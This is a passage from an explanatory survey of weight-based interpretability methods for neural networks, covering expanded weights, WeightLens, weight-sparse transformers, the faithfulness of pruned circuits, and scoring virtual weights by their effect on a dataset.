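Some important connections pass through an intermediate layer. InceptionV1 often squeezes many channels into a few before a large filter, to save computation, and the squeezed channels tend to have mixed meanings. Voss and colleagues skip over them with *expanded weights*. For each path from the first unit to the last, they multiply the weights along the path, and then they add up the results:

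expanded weight from i to k = Σⱼ (weight from i to j) × (weight from j to k)

Expanded weights come from ordinary matrix multiplication, which treats the nonlinear steps as if they were linear. In practice, software computes them as the slope of one unit with respect to another, after each nonlinear step is replaced with the closest linear one. The curve detector grids are already expanded weights, because Olah and colleagues multiplied through a squeezed layer and ignored one ReLU.

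Expanding the weights can make a unit easier to describe. One unit in InceptionV1 takes its five strongest inputs from units that distinguish black and white from colour, but this reveals little about how it uses them. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these connections together detect the absence of colour in the centre of the patch.

But ignoring ReLU can also remove a connection that matters. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

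y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y | Effect on y of raising x by a small amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Falls by that amount |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls by that amount |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rises by that amount |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Rises by that amount |

The output is the absolute value of x, so it depends on nothing but x. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. The expanded weight from x to y is therefore

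(1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0

and a diagram of expanded weights would show no connection at all. The calculation gives the slope that the network would have if both ReLUs were on. No value of x turns both of them on, so the zero describes a situation that never arises.

The XOR network has a milder version of this problem. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the output when x₂ is 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 0. The expanded weight from x₁ to the output is (1 × 1) + (1 × −2) = −1, which matches the direction of the change only in the first case.

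Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in a real network. InceptionV1 has units that respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. *Boundary detectors* in the next layer combine these units in both directions, fine to smooth and smooth to fine. A texture unit two layers back therefore excites a boundary detector in some images and inhibits it in others. Its expanded weights to the detector are close to zero, even though its influence is strong in both cases.

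Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the largest slope that any input could produce, or at the slope for a particular example. For the absolute value network, the largest slope is 1, and the slope at x = 3 is also 1, so either would reveal the connection. An average over examples might not, because the slopes cancel to zero if x is positive in half the dataset and negative in the other half. They also propose factoring the slopes from many examples into a few typical cases, which would keep the positive and negative slopes separate.

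### The largest weights and the rest

Even with good labels, a tool can draw only a small share of the connections. Voss and colleagues generally show the largest weights, and say they don't know how much the many small ones matter. They suspect that units with several meanings hide something important among the small weights.

The tail of small weights is hard to dismiss because together they can contribute more than the large ones. Suppose a unit has ten incoming weights of 1 and 1,000 of 0.02, and every sending unit has an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 10 to the total and the small ones contribute 20. If half the small weights were −0.02 instead, their contributions would cancel, but they could still matter on an input that activates mainly the units with positive weights. Whether the small weights matter depends on which units are active together, which can't be determined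 from the weights alone. Similarly, a large weight has no effect if the two units it joins are never active on the same input.

A visualisation can also summarise the weights instead of showing a selection of them. Voss and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to six of the units that compare fine texture with smoothness. Two patterns, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, explained much of the units' incoming weights, and the units differed mainly in the position of each pattern. A viewer can then expand each pattern to see which earlier units contribute to it.

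This has drawbacks of its own. For a boundary detector, the basic method puts both directions into a single pattern, which makes the pattern as confusing as the unit. ReLU acts on units, not patterns, which complicates the arithmetic of the next step. If every unit has its own set of patterns, nobody can combine the separate pictures into one account of the network.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) takes this idea further by splitting a weight matrix into components while learning the features that each component reads and writes. These features serve roughly as labels for the components. The method worked on language models including GPT-2 and Gemma 2. For a known GPT-2 circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence, it narrowed the explanation to individual weight components. Because the method learns from activations, it lacks the independence from data that made weights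 attractive to study.

### Describing a feature from its weights

Language models have a convenient source of labels, because both ends of the network correspond to tokens. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents *WeightLens* as a way to use these labels to describe transcoder features without a dataset or a second language model.

A transcoder feature has a list of incoming weights, which determine what activates it, and a list of outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. WeightLens works through the layers in order and describes each feature in three steps:

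1. It multiplies the feature's incoming weights by the model's list of numbers for every token, which gives each token a score. Tokens with exceptionally high scores become candidates. The outgoing weights give the tokens that the feature promotes, as on Neuronpedia's pages.
2. It multiplies the outgoing weights of every feature in earlier layers by this feature's incoming weights. Where the result is exceptionally high, the earlier feature's tokens become candidates too.
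3. It runs each candidate token through the model alone and keeps those that activate the feature. It then merges different forms of the same word.

For the second step, "exceptionally high" means more than three standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 0.13% would pass by chance, or 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer, so the third step is essential. For example, the strongest connections for a feature about insects that live on plants included a feature for frequently asked questions, which the third step removed.

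The second step can also help explain a feature that the first step gets wrong. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 activates on the word "all". Its highest-scoring tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. It also has a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 whose highest-scoring tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". When Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran the model on a sentence ending in "all", both the connection and the word's own contribution were large.

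### How the descriptions compare

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with Neuronpedia's labels and with labels based on 15 texts drawn from each feature's 1,000 strongest activations. A language model helped to score all of them in four ways. *Clarity* is high if new texts written from the description activate the feature. *Responsiveness* is high if the feature activates more strongly on existing texts that fit the description than on others. *Purity* is high if it activates only on those texts. *Faithfulness* is high if changing the feature changes how often the concept appears in the model's output. Averaging their scores over ten layers of Gemma 2 gives:

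| Score | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | Labels from 15 top texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A WeightLens description is a short list of tokens that the tool has already tested, so new texts containing them activate the feature, as expected. Low purity means that the feature also activates on inputs the list doesn't cover. Faithfulness scores are near zero for all the methods, and WeightLens does no worse than the others. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy in the model, since changing one transcoder feature rarely affects the output much.

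The comparison favours WeightLens in one respect, because it can cover only features that WeightLens describes. These were 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 and 25.4% in Llama 3.2. Most of the rest depend on context from other tokens, which arrives through attention. Neuronpedia's labels also scored worse where WeightLens failed, so these features aren't easy for the other methods either.

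The check on single tokens sometimes rejects words that correctly describe a feature. One feature activates on Python code that draws graphs, and an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. Neither word activates the later feature when it appears alone, so WeightLens drops both. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature, including in ordinary text. The resulting description is accurate but leaves out the graphs.

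To describe features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a second tool, CircuitLens, which does use a dataset. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through attention, and which of the model's next words the feature influenced. One feature activates on words like "on" and mainly makes the model continue with phrases like "the basis of". Adding the tokens from WeightLens generally improved CircuitLens's descriptions when the dataset was small.

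Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran a related test on sparse autoencoder features. They counted a feature as tied to particular tokens if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two sizes of Gemma 2 passed, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. The share depends on thresholds they set by inspection, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds. WeightLens also described fewer features in the middle layers of Gemma 2, but not in those of GPT-2.

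Liu and Deng then checked whether the scores predicted a real effect. They switched off 100 of these features per layer, one at a time, on the text that activated each most strongly, and measured the change in the score of that feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than for a control feature of matching strength. A large difference was likely because they had chosen features that push towards a few tokens, but the test confirms that later layers don't cancel the push. Some features also strongly affected which positions the next layer's attention heads attended to, which a list of tokens doesn't show.

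### Every weight on one screen

A tool can show every weight in a network by giving each one its own pixel. *WeightScope* (Gerg, 2026) does this for networks of up to about 20 million weights while they train. It takes the weights as one long list and lays the list along a *Hilbert curve*, a line that folds back and forth until it fills a square. Weights close together in the list stay close together on the screen, so a layer forms a compact patch instead of a thin stripe. However, weights that are close on the screen can be far apart in the list. On a 4-by-4 grid, for example, the 2nd and 15th weights sit side by side.

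The user can colour the map by each weight's value, by how much it has just changed, or by its gradient (the slope of the loss as the weight changes). During training, the user can select any region with a brush and either freeze its weights, which stops them from changing, or set them to zero. The user can then watch the loss on the training data and separate validation data. Gerg demonstrates this on a network that classifies small photographs, freezing part of the early layers and temporarily zeroing a strip across the middle.

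Such a map can show which parts of a network are still learning, and when they stop. *LLM Brainscan*, a gallery exhibit by the ANU School of Cybernetics, shows a small language model in a similar way. The weights start as random speckle and form horizontal bands within the first day. After that they change little, but the model's writing keeps improving for the rest of the week, from half-formed words to fluent prose. A viewer judging progress by the weights would think learning was nearly over while the text was still poor.

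An 8K display has 7,680 × 4,320 pixels, or about 33 million. The ANU School of Cybernetics gave the exhibit's model about 30 million weights so that they would all fit on one display. At one pixel per weight, a model with two billion weights would need about 60 such displays.

A weight's position on the map shows which layer it belongs to, if the user knows where each layer begins, but not what the weight does. Reordering the units in a hidden layer would change the picture without changing what the network computes, so a shape that spans several units may only reflect their order. Comparing two networks by position can mislead for the same reason, since their matching units may be in different places.

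The brush has similar limits. A painted region can include half of one unit's weights and a few of another's, so if the loss rises after zeroing, something in the region mattered, but the user can't tell which unit or for what. Zeroing a region of the same size elsewhere in the layer for comparison would help, for the same reason that Li and Subramani compared circuits with random components. If the user freezes the region instead and the loss keeps falling, the network can do without further changes to those weights, but it may still depend heavily on their current values.

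## Making the weights few enough to draw

A readable weight diagram of an ordinary network has to leave out most of the weights, and nobody knows how much the missing ones matter. Researchers can instead train a network in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so a diagram can show every remaining connection. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code.

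### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, trained with an added rule. After each training step, the program keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it could keep only half the entries, for example, (0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −0.7) would become (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). A weight at zero can return if a later step makes it large enough to be kept. Training begins with every weight available, and the limit gradually tightens until, in the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

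The limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, so the researchers can widen a model without adding nonzero weights, which leaves each neuron with fewer connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

Sparse weights also make single coordinates of the residual stream worth looking at. In an ordinary transformer those coordinates are arbitrary, because one can rotate them freely. But rotating a sparse weight matrix usually turns many of its zeros into nonzero numbers, which the training rule forbids. A single coordinate, which Gao and colleagues call a residual channel, can therefore come to represent one concept.

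### Finding the circuit for one task

The remaining weights are too many for one diagram. OpenAI released a model with 475 million weights, and keeping 1 in 1,000 of them would leave 475,000 connections. Gao and colleagues therefore look for the part of the model that performs one simple task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one, the model has to follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

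They divide the model into *nodes* joined by *edges*. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a switch. Turning it off mean-ablates the node, replacing its value with its average over the training data for every token of every prompt.

There are far too many combinations of switches to try them all, so a program learns the settings. Each switch has an adjustable number t and is on when t is positive. The program leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the values of t to reduce

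task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. A switch that jumps from off to on has no useful slope for training to follow, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The goal is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

### Closing a string

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. Gao and colleagues draw all 12 nodes and 9 edges of the circuit for matching the closing mark to the opening one.

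The circuit relies on an attention head, which computes three things for each token: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The current token compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens, gives most attention to those that match best, and receives an average of their values weighted by attention. Here each of the three needs only one number. The circuit works as follows:

1. The list of numbers for the opening token puts single and double quotes into different residual channels.
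2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine those channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. A head in a later attention layer uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so that token attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
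4. A positive result raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative one raises the score of the single quote.

Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere. Attention depends on the exponential of query times key, so the opening quote receives

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 0.94

of the attention. The head's output is 0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single one, however many words of the string lie between, as long as there are not so many that they dilute the attention.

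The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope that someone could trace such a circuit from its weights alone, without choosing a task first. But they chose worked examples that looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand and changing activations to check what each node did.

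### A prediction from counting brackets

A harder task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. Channels in the model detect opening brackets. An attention head that weights all tokens in the context almost equally then averages this signal. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is above it.

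Averaging is an odd way to count, because the result also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrongly |
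| Short flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 24 | 0.08 | `]]`, wrongly |

The model made both mistakes that Gao and colleagues had predicted from the circuit. Long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit, and the errors varied with the activation of the channel that carries the average. This is much stronger evidence than a sensible-looking diagram, because the researchers had not used long lists to find the circuit.

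Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on the longer lists. They may count brackets the same way, but this result doesn't establish that, because other methods of counting could also get worse with length.

The simplified diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues also merged some nodes that seemed redundant. They think tracing this circuit without data from the task would be difficult.

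The circuit for the choice between `.add` and `+=` is even less complete. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set or string. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieves the type. This explains the route the information takes, but not every node along it is easy to interpret.

### How much smaller the circuits are

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks, than those in a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. Gao and colleagues measure size mainly by counting edges, which favours sparse models to some extent. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have a few.

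Two further tests showed that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. Fixing every node outside a circuit at its average preserved performance on the task, while fixing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged it. Both tests used only the prompts for one task, and a node can do something else on other text. When Gao and colleagues checked the string-closing nodes on the model's general training data, only some had exactly one meaning. In the more complex circuits, concepts often remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

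Removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. This suggests that a model can sometimes be made easier to read without becoming less capable, although the wider models took more compute to train.

### Two ways into the same weights

OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* lets anyone explore the circuits on their own computer. The user chooses a model, a task, a pruning run and a limit on the number of nodes. The viewer plots the circuit's nodes with their activations on sample text and the effect of ablating each node. Users can hover and click to see more detail, and change the limit to see which nodes appear only in larger circuits.

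OpenAI's release includes pruning runs from two older, unpublished algorithms as well as the published one, so a user can easily end up viewing a circuit found by a different method from the paper's. The string-closing model also comes from a somewhat older training procedure.

Neuronpedia's 2026 viewer starts from a neuron instead of a task. The user picks an MLP layer and a neuron, which appears in the middle of the screen. Vertical lines represent the residual channels that feed it, and the channels it writes to leave from the bottom. Other neurons that write to or read from those channels appear at the sides, each with an automatic label. Hovering over a neuron or channel shows its details, including the feature pages described earlier. Weightpedia, a separate site for the same model, starts from single weights.

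The Neuronpedia viewer shows only MLP layers. In a circuit like the string-closing one, it could show the two neurons that detect and classify quotes but not the attention head that uses their outputs. Lin and colleagues warn that their work, which includes this viewer, is not fully validated, and advise caution before using it for research.

### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips multiply full matrices efficiently and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think better software could help but accept that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

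Complex behaviour might still be hard to draw even if the method took less compute. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Leo Gao's post announcing the paper (2025), asked how the approach would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuits for complex behaviours could be enormous and might need automated tools to interpret, and that some behaviours may have no simple description.

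They propose two ways to make the work useful anyway. One is to build readable models up to roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that also occur in larger models. The other is to explain a capable model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals.

### When a readable circuit is wrong

A more basic objection is that pruning can produce a circuit the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories and reproduced part of the original result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, even though Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

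Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed only about 10 nodes, but a circuit of 30 is still small enough to draw and explain.

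The circuit for the sensible task was also misleading. In the original model, an attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and worked only because the remaining value nodes responded to names and almost nothing else. A diagram of this circuit omits the step in which the original model finds the name.

Pruning changed the meaning of other nodes. In a different circuit, one node was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names after pruning. Drori's interactive viewer can show a node's activations in either the original or the pruned model, so a user can check for such changes.

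The clearest failure came from prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender.

| First name | Second name | Correct word | Rule: match the first name | Rule: opposite of the second name |
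|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The original model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it was mostly not using the second rule. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts, which are only a slight variation on the task that defined the circuits.

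### How pruning invents a circuit

Removing nodes can create behaviour as well as isolate it. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score for "when" after a female name, and another subtracts 3. The two cancel, so the name has no effect on the model's score. If the pruning program removes only the second node, the remaining circuit predicts "when" after female names, which the full model does not do.

Rescaling can also help a small circuit succeed. Before computing its final scores, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the stream has length 100 and a node contributes 2 towards the correct word, rescaling to length 10 reduces that contribution to 0.2. If pruning leaves the stream with length 4, the same step raises the contribution to 5. When Drori made the pruned model use the original scaling factors, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This change improved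 the results on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened them in a smaller one.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training itself. Unlike the original work, Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Someone replying to the post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

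The criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to most, because its predictions held in the complete model. For the other circuits, good performance after pruning is weak evidence. In reply to Drori, a developer of the parameter decomposition method suggested a harder test, in which the circuit's nodes stay on and an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate. In the example with two cancelling nodes, the adversary would leave the second one on, and the circuit would fail.

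### Bridges to a dense model

Most people want to understand existing models, which are dense, and they may not always need to retrain them to get sparse circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense model's MLP neurons can give circuits as sparse as those made from autoencoder features. But each of those neurons still connects to thousands of others, so finding the important neurons doesn't make their weights easy to draw.

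Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model to imitate a dense one, layer by layer. Before every attention and MLP layer, they added a *bridge*. One half translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back. Training requires the translations to be accurate and the combined system to make nearly the same predictions as the dense model when a run starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

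A user can then edit a readable channel in the sparse model and carry the change across the bridge. Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quote, and changed the quote-type channel as if the string had opened with a single quote. The dense model's probability of a single closing quote rose steeply. In another test, they used a line containing `return True`, which should end without a colon, and edited a channel to resemble `while True`, which needs one. The probability of a colon rose, but less sharply.

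These edits show that the dense model uses information corresponding to the sparse channels, but it may compute that information through different connections, so the sparse diagram may not describe the dense weights accurately. OpenAI released two bridged models, but Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Replacing one dense matrix with two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition* (SWD) works directly on the weights of an existing model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as a product:

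W ≈ AB

Both A and B contain many zeros. Their product adds a row of units between the layer's inputs and outputs, and each unit connects some of the inputs to some of the outputs. A unit that connects 20 inputs to 20 outputs needs 40 edges, while connecting them directly would take 400.

The program chooses A and B to reproduce the layer's outputs on a small sample of text. It can also fit W without any text, but then it uses some of its limited edges for inputs the layer rarely receives. At the same sparsity, fitting to text generally preserves the original behaviour better, although the resulting weights are further from the originals.

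Yan and colleagues tested SWD by replacing one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion weights. It matched the accuracy of trained replacements such as transcoders while using less than 1% as much data. SWD circuits also needed fewer edges to reach the same sufficiency or necessity. Counting edges again favours SWD, because a transcoder feature can read from and write to every coordinate.

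They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 together. Small errors built up across the layers, giving a loss of 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 and used about 140 times as much text. On two of four tasks, removing SWD's circuits caused damage, while removing the from-scratch model's circuits caused little or none.

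The comparison favours SWD less if the goal is a drawing. Both models kept about a third as many nonzero weights as the original, whereas only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero in OpenAI's sparsest models. For one of their audits, Yan and colleagues divided 12 matrices of about 2.4 million weights each into 9,208 units. Even with a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrices, each unit would have about 770 connections. Their diagram of a circuit for comparing numbers therefore shows six units, and each arrow represents many weights. Four of the six units responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. The paper's figures of these circuits are static.

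### Splitting the weights into a sum

Parameter decomposition keeps the original weights but expresses them as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which the model should need for any one input. A simple piece reads one combination of a layer's inputs and writes it in one fixed direction. The XOR network's four hidden weights, all equal to 1, form a single piece that adds x₁ + x₂ to both hidden units. A larger matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts that share neurons.

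The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used slopes to estimate which pieces mattered for an input. Goodfire, a company that develops these methods, found that it was too sensitive to its settings and needed too much computation for larger models. Each piece could also be as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, uses the simple pieces instead. A second network predicts which pieces are unimportant for an input, and training checks the prediction by weakening those pieces at random. If the output changes, some of them mattered. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended this method to transformers and found pieces of GPT-2 related to concepts such as golf and basketball.

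Random checks can miss a harmful combination of weakened pieces, so the latest version searches for one. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) call this version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. During training, an adversary adjusts how much to weaken each supposedly unimportant piece to damage the output as much as possible. The pieces pass only if the model still behaves almost normally.

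In a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, VPD divided 24 matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them for each token. With only the pieces marked as important, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore captures much of the model's behaviour but loses a good deal of what the model learned later.

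In one interactive panel of the online article, a reader can browse the examples on which each piece matters. In another, the reader chooses pairs of query and key pieces and sees how much attention each pair contributes. One pair makes several heads attend to recent words, and deselecting it largely removes that attention in all of them. A diagram with one box per head would have split this behaviour across several boxes.

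### Six pieces or 150

Braun and colleagues also traced how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown." They first searched for a small set of pieces that would predict the word with everything else off, much as in ordinary pruning, and found six. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, while others make a pronoun more likely after "lost". When they repeated the search with the adversary, 150 pieces were left.

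| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability after adversarial ablation of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, so the six pieces perform better alone than the entire model. Some of the remaining pieces push towards other words, and others counteract that push. When the adversary removes only the counteracting pieces, "her" almost vanishes from the prediction, so the six pieces' better result does not show that the rest of the model just gets in the way.

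The six-piece diagram is still useful because it shows two routes that are also among the strongest in the larger diagram, and it gives the same prediction for "The lady lost her crown." But it omits most of what determines the model's choice. The larger diagram is more faithful but much harder to read, and Braun and colleagues don't attempt to explain all of it.

The number of pieces that count as important also depends on the strength of the adversary. The decomposed model still predicted reasonably well after 20 rounds of adversarial adjustment, but its predictions broke down completely after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every attack, since an adversary with enough freedom can combine small, meaningless effects into a large one. No one has established how strong an attack it should survive.

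The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. But when Yan and colleagues used VPD to replace a single matrix in GPT-2, the model's loss stayed too high for a fair comparison of circuits, so they switched to a modified version of VPD trained to reproduce that matrix's outputs.

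## Scoring each weight by its effect on a dataset

Most weight diagrams show the largest weights, but a large weight matters only if its source is active when its target could change the model's answer. The weight alone doesn't show whether this happens, so researchers have started testing individual weights on large amounts of text.

### Where useless connections come from

Some large weights are by-products of superposition. In the earlier example, where two neurons store three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart, concept A affects the detector for concept B with a strength of

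(1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5

This number is a *virtual weight*, the direct linear effect of one component on another through a channel they share. To calculate it, multiply what the first component writes by what the second reads. Unlike an expanded weight, it doesn't skip over any nonlinear steps. The example has nine virtual weights:

| | Detector for A | Detector for B | Detector for C |
|---|---|---|---|
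| Concept A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Concept B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Concept C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the weights of 1 are useful. The other weights exist because two neurons can't hold three directions at right angles to each other. With five evenly spaced concepts, some of these unwanted weights would be positive, at 0.31, so each concept would slightly activate its neighbours' detectors.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference weights in small artificial networks. They trained two networks from different random starting points to store 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. The researchers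 call these results preliminary.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same problem in a model trained on real text and code. Their transformer, built at Anthropic, has one layer and about 2.9 million weights. It has 5,120 possible inputs, made up of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP layer and calculated every virtual weight between the model's tokens, positions, features and output scores.

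| Connection | Number of pairs | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to output scores | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to output scores | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to output scores, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
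| Pairs of inputs, which determine where the four heads attend | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights give exactly the same outputs as the original model.

The original needs far fewer weights because every connection passes through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. For example, the 21 million weights from inputs to output scores are the product of a 5,120-by-256 table and a 256-by-4,096 table, which together hold about 2.4 million numbers. Training can adjust only these numbers, so it can't set the 21 million weights independently, and a change that improves one connection also alters many others.

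When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", its last step is to predict "E" after "IN". The token "IN" has a direct virtual weight to every possible next token, and the largest is to "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

The model still predicts "E" because several routes contribute to the final scores. The direct route from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely" and the MLP route to "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, and its total is the highest.

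### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions. At one position in a text, let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the output scores, and let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

effectiveness = ½ × average over the data of Varₚ(a)

where Varₚ(a) is the variance of the amounts in a, with each token counted in proportion to its probability:

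Varₚ(a) = Σ pᵢaᵢ² − (Σ pᵢaᵢ)²

The formula uses variance because variance is zero when every score changes by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Half the variance approximates the *KL divergence* between the probabilities with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

If the weight affects only one token's score, the formula for a single position reduces to ½p(1 − p)a².

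| Contribution to the score | Token's probability | Effectiveness at that position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | ½ × 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 4 ≈ 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.3 | ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.105 |

The second contribution is half as large but about 500 times as effective, because the first goes to a token to which the model assigns almost no probability. The exact divergences are about 0.0001 and 0.09, so the approximation ranks the two correctly. Positions where the source is inactive count as zero in the average, so if the second weight's source is active on one token in 1,000, the weight's overall effectiveness is about 0.0001.

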